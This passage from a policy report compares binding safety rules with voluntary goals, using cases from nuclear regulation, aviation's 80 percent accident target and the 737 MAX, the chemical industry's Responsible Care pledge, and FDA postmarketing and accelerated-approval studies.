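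The commission also described how the rules had stayed voluntary. Regulators told operators that they need not plan for a long blackout because one was unlikely, then asked the operators to write the justification for this exemption. TEPCO resisted new requirements because they might interrupt operations or weaken its position in lawsuits. During the accident, its emergency manual was of little use because parts of the diagrams were missing and workers were trying to follow them by flashlight.

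This is strong evidence against relying on an operator's goodwill when a danger is rare and expensive to guard against, but weaker evidence that a binding rule would have prevented the meltdowns, because the regulators who left the measures voluntary would also have written and enforced the rule. The officials who let companies draft the reasons for having no blackout requirement might also have let them draft a weak requirement. The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, which rewording the rules would not have ended.

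Japan replaced its regulator as well as its rules. A new Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012, and in July 2013 it made measures against severe accidents compulsory, including for existing plants. Operators had to prove that a reactor complied before restarting it. Sendai 1 was the first to restart under the new rules, in August 2015.

The new authority also had to enforce a deadline on running plants. Operators had five years to build backup control facilities for use after a terrorist attack. The authority had already given them more time once by starting the five years later, but it refused when companies asked for another extension in 2019. Sendai 1 was otherwise fit to run and no accident threatened, but it shut down in March 2020 because its backup facility was not ready. It stayed closed until that November.

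The American response to Fukushima combined orders and voluntary measures. In March 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to be able to cool its fuel through a long blackout and to install better instruments on its spent fuel pools. Palo Verde's owner reported full compliance with the order on instruments in December 2015, and the NRC planned inspections to check. But in 2015 the NRC's commissioners declined to make operators' guidelines for managing a melting core compulsory, so these remained an industry commitment.

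### Rewriting the American rules

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. The order also set an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors and a national goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050, according to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026).

The 18 months ended on 23 November 2026, before the work was finished. The NRC had completed a licensing framework for new kinds of reactor in March. In October it issued a rule letting applicants reuse safety data from federal demonstration reactors, and on 3 November it published faster procedures for contested licences. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes these procedures as the largest changes to the agency's hearing rules since 2004. The NRC dropped some of its proposals after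 public comment, including limits on who may represent the public at hearings.

Another rule would reduce the work of the advisory committee that devised the first trial safety goals. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee would no longer routinely review licence renewals and would lose the power to recommend a new regulation and receive an answer within 90 days. The rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

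The proposed change to radiation protection bears most directly on goals and rules. Exact limits cap the dose that a worker or a member of the public may receive. For 50 years, operators have also had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" below those limits. This duty is vague but legally binding, and it keeps operators from treating the limits as targets. The NRC proposes to drop the duty, McDermott (2026) reported in July in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*. The limits would stay, and operators would have to take stricter precautions as doses approached them.

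Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, says the change only removes ambiguity, and the agency expects the remaining standards and industry practice to keep doses down. He may be right about existing plants, which have built up habits and equipment over decades. A company designing a new reactor has no such habits and could easily treat an exact limit as its design target. At the end of August, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* that the agency was still preparing the change.

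The shutdown rule remains in the Code of Federal Regulations, in a section on technical specifications that was last amended in December 2024 and was still in force in July 2026. But enforcing it takes experienced people, and the NRC has been losing them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the departing staff were "the very senior, most experienced folks" (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). Inspectors at Davis-Besse saw the acid deposits and didn't know what they meant, and a less experienced staff would be more likely to repeat that mistake.

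### Who bent the rules

In the American cases, the regulator relaxed the requirement at the operator's request before the operator had openly broken it, as Kydland and Prescott's theory would predict. Japan's earlier regulators gave in even sooner, by never writing the rule.

Rules held best when a plant would close, or stay closed, unless officials acted. A reactor that has passed a safety limit stays off until the NRC agrees to a restart, and Davis-Besse waited two years for permission. Sendai 1 stopped because the Japanese authority declined to act on a request. Inaction would also have closed Palo Verde, and the NRC still changed the deadline, but the owner had to obtain a written, public decision within ten days, and a dissenting official could attack it. Before its shutdown, Davis-Besse would keep running unless officials ordered it to close, and they drafted an order but never issued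 it.

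## Do goals without penalties change behaviour? Evidence from aviation and the chemical industry

Nuclear regulators could punish plants but sometimes chose not to. In 1997 American aviation adopted a goal of cutting its fatal accident rate by 80 percent in ten years, with no penalty for missing it. Chemical companies had made a vaguer promise in 1989 to keep improving their safety and environmental performance, and nobody could fine them for breaking it either.

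Supporters of goals predict that a precise, ambitious target will lead companies to do safety work that no rule demands. Supporters of binding rules expect most of the gains to come from legally required measures. Those who think only outside enforcement counts expect companies to keep voluntary promises where a regulator might step in and neglect them elsewhere. Those who would combine goals with binding rules expect goals to work best above a legal minimum, which is roughly how aviation operates.

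### The 80 percent target

In 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing 110 people, and TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing 230. President Clinton set up the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security under Vice President Al Gore. Its *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) found that US airlines had about 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures, a rate that had stayed "low, but flat" for two decades. With traffic growing, a flat rate meant more crashes. Boeing projected that by 2015 an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week.

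GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000) reports that in January 1995 more than 1,000 officials from government, companies and unions had already agreed to pursue zero accidents and listed 173 high-priority measures. The Gore commission thought an 80 percent cut was more realistic, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported. Many people still scoffed at that target, according to AviationPros' *U.S. on Pace to Cut Accidents by 80%* (2006), but experts at NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, believed the industry could meet it with enough resources.

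The commission wanted the government to set goals and let companies help decide how to reach them, but said officials must use their full authority against companies that would not cooperate. It also asked for its recommendations to be included in the performance agreements that the heads of the FAA and the Transportation Department sign with the president, to make those officials accountable for carrying them out.

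Boeing, the airlines' trade association and the pilots' union had started a joint safety group a month before the commission reported. *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*, by Bozin, who was the trade association's safety director, describes the group's 1998 merger with the FAA's own effort. The new body, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, included engine makers, NASA and the Defense Department, and adopted the 80 percent target for the larger US airlines. *Safer Skies Position Report* (Duke, 2003) gives the baseline as the average rate for 1994 to 1996.

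For each type of crash, a group of experts reconstructed the chain of events and listed ways to break it. A second group decided which of these were practical and planned how to introduce them. Bozin explained that new aircraft designs could not help much within ten years, because manufacturers had already built or designed most of the airliners that would be flying in 2007. The team needed measures that airlines could apply to existing aircraft and crews.

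GAO counted 85 fatal accidents in US commercial aviation from 1988 to 1997. The FAA and its partners chose to work on six problems that accounted for 79 percent of them. Three of the six accounted for 58 accidents: pilots losing control, pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and accidents during approach and landing. Solving all six problems would therefore have cut fatal accidents by slightly less than 80 percent, although the FAA was also working separately on other dangers, such as fuel tank explosions.

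The same initiative set a much easier goal for general aviation, which covers private and business flying and had 98 percent of the country's fatal accidents. Its organisers aimed for 350 fatal accidents in 2007, about 20 percent below their forecast. They also set an interim goal of 379 a year for the next three years. There had been only 354 in 1999, so fatal accidents could increase and still meet the interim goal. GAO asked for a harder goal, and the FAA agreed to set one.

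### What the industry achieved

In June 2006 the FAA said that the airlines were on pace to reach the 80 percent target. In October 2007 the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that fatal crashes had fallen 65 percent over the decade, a large improvement but short of the target.

The FAA now gives a higher number, reporting in *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) that the "fatality risk" of US commercial flying fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. This measure weights each crash by the share of people on board who die, so a crash that kills everyone counts as 1 and one that kills a tenth counts as 0.1. In the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023), 65 accidents add up to 13.9 on this measure.

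The commission had set its target for fatal accidents, so anyone who reads only the later figure for fatality risk will think that the airlines beat the target. Fatality risk may still be the better measure of a passenger's danger. GAO had warned in 2000 that the FAA was calculating the accident rate per departure while the Transportation Department was calculating it per flight hour. Because nobody faced a penalty, there was no need to settle which measure would determine whether the target had been met.

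### How much the goal contributed

The baseline years were unusually bad. Accidents killed 787 people on US airlines from 1994 to 1996, compared with 123 in the previous four years, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*. From 1997 to 1999 they killed 21. The goal can't explain much of that drop, because by April 2000 the initiative had begun introducing measures for only five of its 16 chosen problems. Officials set the target after a run of disasters, and accident figures usually improve after such a run even if nobody acts. The official measure was based on fatal accidents, whose number varies less than the number of deaths, so the bad baseline probably distorted it less.

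Flying was also becoming safer around the world. A study reported by Werfelman (2024) found that the risk of dying on a scheduled flight had roughly halved every ten years for five decades. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, gave the study's figures for each period.

| Period | Worldwide risk of death per boarding | Fall from the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
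| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 53 percent |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 42 percent |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 52 percent |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 66 percent |

If American fatal crashes would have halved anyway, the goal could account for at most 15 of the 65 percentage points by which they fell. If the American rate would have stayed flat, as it had for two decades, the goal could account for all 65. The comparison is rough, since one figure counts crashes and the other deaths, but it shows that any estimate of the goal's effect depends heavily on a trend that nobody can observe.

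The FAA itself credits new aircraft and new regulations as well as the safety team. The commission had expected airlines to finish replacing or overhauling their fleets by 2000 even without a target.

Terrain warning systems show how hard it is to separate the effects of goals from those of rules. The equipment that airlines had carried since the late 1970s alerted pilots only when they were about to hit the ground. Newer systems compare the aircraft's position with a digital map and can warn them earlier. The FAA issued a rule requiring the newer systems in March 2000, but GAO found that airlines had begun installing them before the rule and before the safety team finished its report on crashes into terrain. The commission was already praising airlines for installing them voluntarily when it proposed the target.

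So neither the goal nor the rule started the change, although some airlines were probably acting early on a requirement they expected. The rule then brought in companies that would otherwise have waited. By early 2009, no aircraft with a working system of this kind had ever flown into the ground under its pilots' control, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009).

Other voluntary measures came before the target. In December 1996 most major US airlines agreed to put smoke detectors in cargo holds, ending a deadlock that had lasted most of a decade. The following month Gore announced that Boeing, working with government agencies, had a plan to modify the rudders on hundreds of its 737s. The commission expected much of the work to be complete before the government could finish writing a rule. Recent crashes and the prospect of regulation were apparently enough to prompt both measures.

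The goal probably helped most by getting people to agree on priorities. GAO found that various bodies had made over a thousand safety recommendations during the 1990s while the accident rate hardly moved, and officials blamed poor coordination between groups studying the same problems separately. A shared target and a shared list of causes gave these groups a reason to drop weaker ideas. The target alone did not produce this benefit, since the industry group had begun analysing accidents before the target existed.

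### Voluntary measures with inspectors behind them

By 2018 the safety team had adopted more than 100 measures, which airlines introduced voluntarily. FAA inspectors checked whether each airline had considered the risks the team identified, and could increase surveillance of one that hadn't. The FAA had also required all scheduled airlines to have a formal system for finding and managing risks by March 2018, and all 70 met the deadline. Airlines could decide how to deal with a risk, but they could not legally ignore it.

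Pilots and mechanics also report their own mistakes. Since the late 1990s the FAA has generally not punished people for honest errors they report, though it still takes legal action over recklessness or a refusal to fix a problem. This reduces the incentive to hide bad news, which was the weakness Karnofsky described in Anthropic's old rules.

In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway by mistake and reported it. Investigators learned that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, so the crew had seen only the taxiway lights. Reports also showed that terrain warnings sometimes sounded when there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to distrust them. The safety team introduced two measures to reduce these false alarms. This made the warning equipment, which a binding rule had required, more useful.

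### Zero deaths by 2030

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, has a global plan with a goal of no deaths on commercial flights by 2030. The industry is still far from that goal. Scheduled flights had 66 accidents and 72 deaths in 2023, then 95 accidents and 296 deaths in 2024, according to ICAO (2025). In 2025, accidents fell to 85 and fatal accidents fell from ten to four, but deaths rose to 387, according to The Bangladesh Monitor's *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes* (2026). A single crash killed 260 of those people. The airlines' trade body, IATA (2026), which keeps its own count, recorded eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board that year.

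Airlines made about 38 million scheduled flights in 2025 and had 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures, or about four in total. For an even chance of a year without any, the expected number would have to fall to about 0.7, roughly a sixth of the 2025 level. Goal-setting experiments suggest that people give up on targets they cannot reach, and the American industry had already once replaced a goal of zero with an 80 percent reduction. On the other hand, nobody can meet a target of zero and stop improving while accidents still happen. A zero target may do little harm as long as shorter-term targets guide the work, such as the American safety team's aim of halving fatality risk between 2010 and 2025.

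### One in a billion

Aviation's binding rules start with the manufacturer, which must show that any system failure that would cause a catastrophe is "extremely improbable". The usual test is a chance of no more than one in a billion per flight hour, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains where that number came from.

British regulators worked it out in the 1960s for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They took the chance of a severe accident to be about one in a million per flight hour, and estimated that faults in an aircraft's systems caused a tenth of such accidents. That left systems with an allowance of one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up the probability of every possible hazard was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

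(1 in 1,000,000) × (1 in 10) × (1 in 100) = 1 in 1,000,000,000.

American nuclear regulators derived their core-damage benchmark in a similar way, working from an overall level of risk down to something engineers could calculate. In a fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, a failure at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour would happen about once in 333 years. If all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, the fleet would have a disaster about every three years.

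Engineers can't check the limit by flying, because showing it with 95 percent confidence would take about three billion flight hours without the failure, or 1,000 years for that fleet. They instead combine the failure rates of individual parts, which works only if the parts fail independently. For this reason, the limit doesn't apply to single failures. Designers must make sure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

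The exact number appears in non-binding guidance, while the binding regulation uses only the words "extremely improbable". A manufacturer may propose another way to satisfy the regulation, but the FAA must approve it. The FAA also warns that the figures are not goals for the accident rate, and that passing the calculation is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA has kept the figures since the 1970s because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record.

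### The 737 MAX

When the FAA finds a dangerous fault in an aircraft already in service, and judges that the fault is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive. This legal order requires owners to inspect or repair the model, or to change how they fly it. An aircraft that does not comply cannot legally fly.

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia. A faulty sensor had caused its flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA issued a directive on 7 November, FlightGlobal reported. The directive told crews how to recognise and counter the problem but did not require Boeing to change the software.

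In December, FAA analysts concluded that the fault, if left uncorrected, could cause as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the agency requires at least a directive when a risk score exceeds 0.02. The MAX scored 15.4, 770 times that threshold. Over the fleet's 40-year life, that is about one crash every two and a half years.

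But the threshold set only a minimum response, which the FAA had already met by issuing a directive. Officials still had to judge whether instructions to pilots were enough. *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (AIN, 2019) reports that they assumed 99 crews in 100 could follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds while many alarms sounded. Aerospace America reported that Steve Dickson, who took over the FAA in 2019, defended the decision by saying the agency had believed the directive was sufficient.

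On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, bringing the death toll of the two accidents to 346. The FAA grounded the model three days later under an emergency order of prohibition (FAA 2022). By then many other countries had banned it from flying. The order stayed in force for 20 months. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists what Boeing and the airlines then had to do, including four design changes, a sensor test and a check flight for each aircraft before it returned to service. As with the Davis-Besse reactor, the regulator became much stricter once operation could not resume without its permission.

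Judgement had also affected the earlier design approval. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct a false activation of the software, so it did not rate one as catastrophic, and the one-in-a-billion test did not apply. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that the agency's later risk method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". Critics of exact thresholds can fairly cite this case, but the estimate was alarming and its imprecision did not cause the inaction. After the crashes, Congress told the FAA to have manufacturers document how fast pilots would need to respond to such failures, and the 2024 guidance includes this.

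### The chemical industry's pledge

The American chemical industry comes closer than aviation to a proper test, because some companies joined its safety pledge and many did not. Aviation has no group of similar airlines that ignored the 80 percent target.

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The industry's main trade association created the Responsible Care programme in October 1989 and made participation a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. The codes set no level of performance. The code on pollution, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste, which a company could satisfy by using less office paper.

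Members assessed their own progress and sent the results to the association each year, and no outsider had to check them. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for poor compliance.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government. The data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below the level they estimated to be normal for its size and type.

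Companies that joined were larger, better known and dirtier than others in their line of business. After the programme began, they improved more slowly than non-members. Before 1990 the two groups had cut emissions at about the same pace. From 1990 non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. King and Lenox suggested that the pledge might have done more to improve non-members' performance, by drawing critics' attention to them.

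The evidence that members did worse than non-members is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own earlier record, the gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start. The study measured routine pollution because accidents like Bhopal were too rare to analyse, so it could have missed improvements in members' emergency planning.

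The whole chemical industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period. If there had been no non-members to compare with, the trade association could easily have credited its pledge with the reduction. Aviation had better results, but there is no comparison group for testing claims about its 80 percent target.

King and Lenox's work may have helped to change the programme. By 2002 the association had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party checks, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Basta later called the move to mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable" in the trade press. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report had found that the research played a direct role in the reform. He concluded that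 successful schemes usually rely on impartial checks and on pressure from campaigners or governments. The industry would have had less reason to add checks if voluntary pledges had worked well without them.

### Why airlines did more than chemical companies

Airlines had an exact target with a date, but chemical companies did not. The goal-setting experiments suggest that Responsible Care's wording would have had a weak effect even if the programme had included penalties. King and Lenox's result is therefore stronger evidence against vague, unchecked promises than against goals in general.

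Airlines also had more reason to want the goal met than chemical companies did. An airline that has a crash loses an aircraft in public view, and frightened passengers may avoid its rivals too. Pilots, whose unions helped choose the safety measures, risk their own lives in a crash. Much of the harm from a chemical plant's emissions falls on its neighbours, and outsiders rarely notice it. King and Lenox point out that the chemical companies had come together because their reputation was threatened. A trade association can protect its members' reputation by improving public opinion without reducing pollution. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that companies can free-ride on the efforts of others.

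Aviation's participants could also see whether they were making progress. By 2018 the FAA's data-sharing programme covered operators responsible for 99 percent of US commercial flights. Analysts could study thousands of minor errors instead of waiting for crashes, and every accident led to a public investigation. Data on 85 fatal accidents in ten years were available for setting the original target, far more than the builders of a new technology usually have. Chemical companies, by contrast, shared advice at meetings but graded their own compliance.

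The regulator's presence is harder to weigh, because the FAA both helped choose safety measures and had the power to require them. The 737 MAX shows that a regulator that works closely with an industry can still be slow to act. In the nuclear industry, King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees that credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American reactor owners run themselves, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Twice the institute gave its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". But reactor owners also had few competitors to undercut them and, like airlines, suffered when one of them had an accident, so the commission may not deserve all the credit.

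## Do enforceable promises get kept, and what do they distort? Evidence from drug regulation

The airlines' target and the chemical companies' pledge carried no penalties, so they can't show what a penalty would have added. American drug regulation provides better evidence. For decades, companies promised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they would keep studying their drugs after approval, and the agency could do almost nothing to a company that didn't. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order many of these studies and to fine companies that failed to carry them out. Since then, companies have made both enforceable and unenforceable promises, often for the same drug.

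Supporters of binding rules predict that companies will finish ordered studies more often, and sooner, than studies they agreed to voluntarily. Supporters of goals expect a company that faces a fine for lateness to bargain for a distant deadline, just as heavier penalties led the operator in the ambition example to promise less. People who would combine the tools expect a strict rule to work for deciding whether a drug can be sold, and softer promises to work for the questions the early trials left open. Sceptics who trust only outside enforcement expect companies to cooperate only while the agency still has something they want, which usually means until approval.

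### The gate

Until 1962, American law let a company start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected to its safety. The company didn't have to show that the drug worked. In September 1960 Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor who reviewed the file, thought the evidence of safety was weak and declared the application incomplete. Whenever Merrell sent more data, the 60 days started again, and she again found the file incomplete. She still hadn't approved the drug in November 1961, when doctors in West Germany linked it to missing and shortened limbs in newborn babies. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children, nearly all of them outside the United States.

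Until the following year, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not act to stop it. Under the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which Congress passed in October 1962, a company may not sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and approval requires "substantial evidence", from adequate and well-controlled trials, that the drug works for its stated use. In the nuclear cases, too, rules held best when inaction kept a plant closed.

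By contrast, a company may begin a trial in people 30 days after filing its plan unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, which bars it from giving the drug to anyone in the trial. The Code of Federal Regulations lists the grounds for a hold, which include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, and too little information to judge the risk. The agency can also stop a later-stage trial whose design is clearly too poor to meet its objectives. It must explain a hold in writing within 30 days, and must respond within 30 days once the company has answered every point.

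These grounds are vague, but the consequence is fixed and immediate, and only the FDA can lift it. A hold also comes before anyone depends on the drug. Officials don't have to take a treatment away from patients or end a product's sales, so they face less of the pressure that nuclear regulators felt when a shutdown was due.

"Substantial evidence" is open to interpretation too, and the FDA's interpretation has loosened. According to the Kaiser Permanente Institute for Health Policy (2022), two or more main trials supported 81 percent of the drugs approved from 1995 to 1997 but only 53 percent of those approved from 2015 to 2017. More approvals also rest on surrogate measures, such as whether a tumour shrinks, rather than direct ones, such as whether patients live longer. The share was 44 percent from 2005 to 2012 and nearly 60 percent from 2015 to 2017.

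Some of this is sensible, because a rare disease may not have enough patients for two large trials. But it postpones part of the evidence until after approval, when the company can already sell the drug.

### Agreed studies and ordered studies

Even a large trial can miss a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000, so the FDA has long asked companies for further studies once a drug is on sale. It made most of these requests just before approval, when it had leverage over companies eager to start selling, according to *FDA's Monitoring of Postmarketing Study Commitments* (2006), a report by the Inspector General of the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services. The report found that the law required only 9 percent of the studies companies promised between 1990 and 2004. Companies agreed to the other 91 percent at the FDA's request, and the FDA had no sanction if they broke those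 agreements.

The FDA often could not tell whether companies were keeping their promises. Companies owed it 336 yearly progress reports in fiscal year 2004, and 35 percent of these were missing or contained nothing about the open studies. FDA staff checked the accuracy of only 30 percent of the reports they received, and told the inspectors that the work was not generally a top priority. The FDA disputed the finding that it could not readily follow the studies' progress, but agreed to improve its tracking system.

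FDA's published figures looked better than this. At the end of September 2006 companies had 1,259 open promises on conventional drugs, and the agency's *Report on the Performance of Drug and Biologics Firms* (2007) classed only 3 percent of them as delayed. It classed 71 percent as "pending", meaning the study had not begun but had not missed its planned start date. Some promises had no schedule, so their studies could never be counted as late. Congress told the agency to review the backlog and, in the words FDA quotes from the 2007 law, to "assign start dates and estimated completion dates".

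That law, the FDA Amendments Act, also made a comparison possible by separating postmarketing requirements, which are studies a company must carry out, from postmarketing commitments, which are studies it has only agreed to carry out. Before 2007 the FDA could require studies of a drug's use in children, of drugs it had approved early on incomplete evidence, and of drugs whose effectiveness had been tested only in animals. The law added studies of known or suspected serious risks. The FDA used this new power for 657 of the 1,256 requirements it issued in the next seven fiscal years, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Is Issuing More Postmarketing Requirements, but Challenges with Oversight Persist* (2016).

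Companies have kept their unenforceable promises, called commitments, more often than their enforceable ones, called requirements. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for fiscal year 2024 follows the promises made in fiscal year 2018. By September 2024, companies had fulfilled 69 of 100 commitments but only 112 of 316 requirements (35 percent). Ten percent of the commitments were behind schedule, compared with 24 percent of the requirements. The FDA had released companies from most of the remaining obligations, usually because a study was no longer feasible or useful, and was still waiting for companies to finish the rest.

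This comparison is not a fair test of penalties, because the two kinds of study differ. A company can decline a commitment, so it will mostly agree to studies it can manage. The FDA orders a study, whether or not the company wants it, when it suspects a serious risk, when nobody has tested the drug in children, or when the drug's benefit is still unconfirmed.

*Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* (Wallach, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues, 2019) covers 110 new drugs approved from 2009 to 2012, of which 56 came with both kinds of promise. Of the 331 commitments, 82 percent were manufacturing checks and other technical studies, and only 33 were for new clinical trials. The FDA's yearly figures leave out the manufacturing work, which removes part of the difference. Even so, the new trials that companies agreed to were modest and typically lasted less than two months.

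The terms were also vague. Approval letters described each of the 33 trials in about 42 words, and only one description gave the number of patients to enrol. A vague promise is easier to keep than an exact one, so the commitments' better record may partly reflect their wording and not just the companies' goodwill.

The FDA imposes every kind of requirement, but its powers over a company that fails to comply differ by kind. Comparing the kinds is therefore more informative than comparing requirements with commitments.

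| Type of promised study | Main sanction for failure | Open in September 2024 | Behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed commitment | Publicity | 386 | 20 percent |
| Required study in children | Charge that the drug is misbranded | 620 | 41 percent |
| Required study of a serious risk | Fines or a misbranding charge | 885 | 25 percent |
| Required trial to confirm a benefit | Withdrawal of approval | 113 | 17 percent |

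Among the required studies, those with heavier sanctions are late less often. Supporters of binding rules would expect this, but differences in how hard the studies are could also explain it. Researchers struggle to recruit children, and studies in children often have to wait for safety data from adults. Craven (2024), in *Study finds a majority of new drug approvals subject to PREA requirements*, reported that more than half of a group of drugs with pediatric study requirements still had unfinished studies after a median of 5.6 years. The 41 percent figure is also the most favorable available, because the FDA counts lateness from the new date when it grants an extension for a study in children but holds other studies to their original schedule.

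Independent researchers give very different completion rates, mostly because they count different things. *New Drug Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments in the US* (2022), a systematic review, found that companies complete commitments more often than requirements, as the FDA's figures also show, but complete at most two-thirds of either. Mezher (2017), in *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*, described work by Steven Woloshin and colleagues, who found that after five to six years 54 percent of studies were complete and 20 percent had not started. The FDA objected that they had mixed requirements with commitments.

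In July 2026, Maximilian Siebert and colleagues reported a much higher figure, with companies completing 76 of 88 trials, or 86 percent (Al-Faruque 2026, *Study*). They looked only at safety and efficacy trials, and their sample was small given that the FDA issues about 300 requirements a year. They also counted trials as completed whether or not they finished on time. The Kaiser Permanente brief found that about three-quarters of studies for drugs approved from 2013 to 2016 were late. But the typical late study that companies did complete was only about six months behind, which matters much less than never finishing.

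By June 2022 the FDA had not fined any company over a late study. The maximum fine is $250,000 for a single violation and $10 million in one proceeding against a company that persists. A drug with sales of $1 billion a year brings in $10 million in under four days. As in the operator's case, a fine this small and unlikely gives a company little reason to keep an expensive promise.

A misbranding charge is far more serious, since a company cannot legally sell a misbranded drug, but officials have been slow to use it. The Inspector General's 2016 report describes the only warning letter sent over the requirements issued in the first seven years. The FDA wrote to the company seven times between May 2010 and February 2012, including three informal emails, before declaring the drug misbranded. About a year later, it confirmed that the company had corrected the violations.

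The law also excuses a company that has "good cause" for a delay, and the agency decides what counts. It didn't issue guidance until July 2023, almost sixteen years after Congress passed the law. Slow recruitment can be a good reason for delay, but a company that doesn't want to finish a trial can also recruit slowly.

### Early approval in return for a later trial

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, when patients, many of them with AIDS, were pressing for faster access to new drugs. It lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. In return, the company must run a confirmatory trial. If the trial fails, or the company doesn't pursue it diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

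The bargain gives companies the most reason to delay the trials that the public most needs, which are those of weak drugs. Suppose a drug earns its maker 100 a year and a failed trial would end sales. Each year of delay is worth 5 on average to a maker that thinks the trial has a 5 percent chance of failing, and 50 to one that thinks the chance is 50 percent.

Evidence from cancer drugs fits this. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covered 102 uses of cancer drugs that won accelerated approval and later converted to regular approval. Those with the greatest benefit converted soonest, while low benefit or safety concerns at the time of approval were associated with delay. The paper advises patients and doctors to treat a late trial as a warning sign. Drugs with large benefits may also convert sooner simply because trials can detect large effects in less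 time.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (September 2022) counted the late trials. The FDA's 2021 approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, against the vote of its own advisory committee, had prompted the review. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2022), the agency had granted 278 accelerated approvals since 1992, and 104 of them still had incomplete trials. Of those 104, 35 (34 percent) were past their planned completion dates. Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals but then some follow-up trials lag* reported that four companies were more than five years late. The Inspector General's explanations for the delays included changes in standard treatment, which can make a trial's original design obsolete, and changes in a drug's ownership.

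### Makena

Makena was a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011 for women who had already had one premature baby. The main evidence was a trial of 463 women, in which 36 percent of those given the hormone delivered before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent of those given a placebo. Delivery before 37 weeks was the surrogate for the benefit that mattered, which was fewer deaths and serious illnesses among the babies.

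The confirmatory trial was already recruiting when the FDA approved the drug, but it took nine years to enrol about 1,700 women. Once American doctors could prescribe Makena, few of their patients had reason to risk getting a placebo, so the researchers found most of their volunteers abroad. In 2019 the company reported that the trial had not shown that the drug reduced early births or serious complications in newborns. About 11 percent of women in each group delivered before 35 weeks, and serious complications affected 5.6 percent of babies whose mothers received Makena and 5.0 percent of those whose mothers received the placebo.

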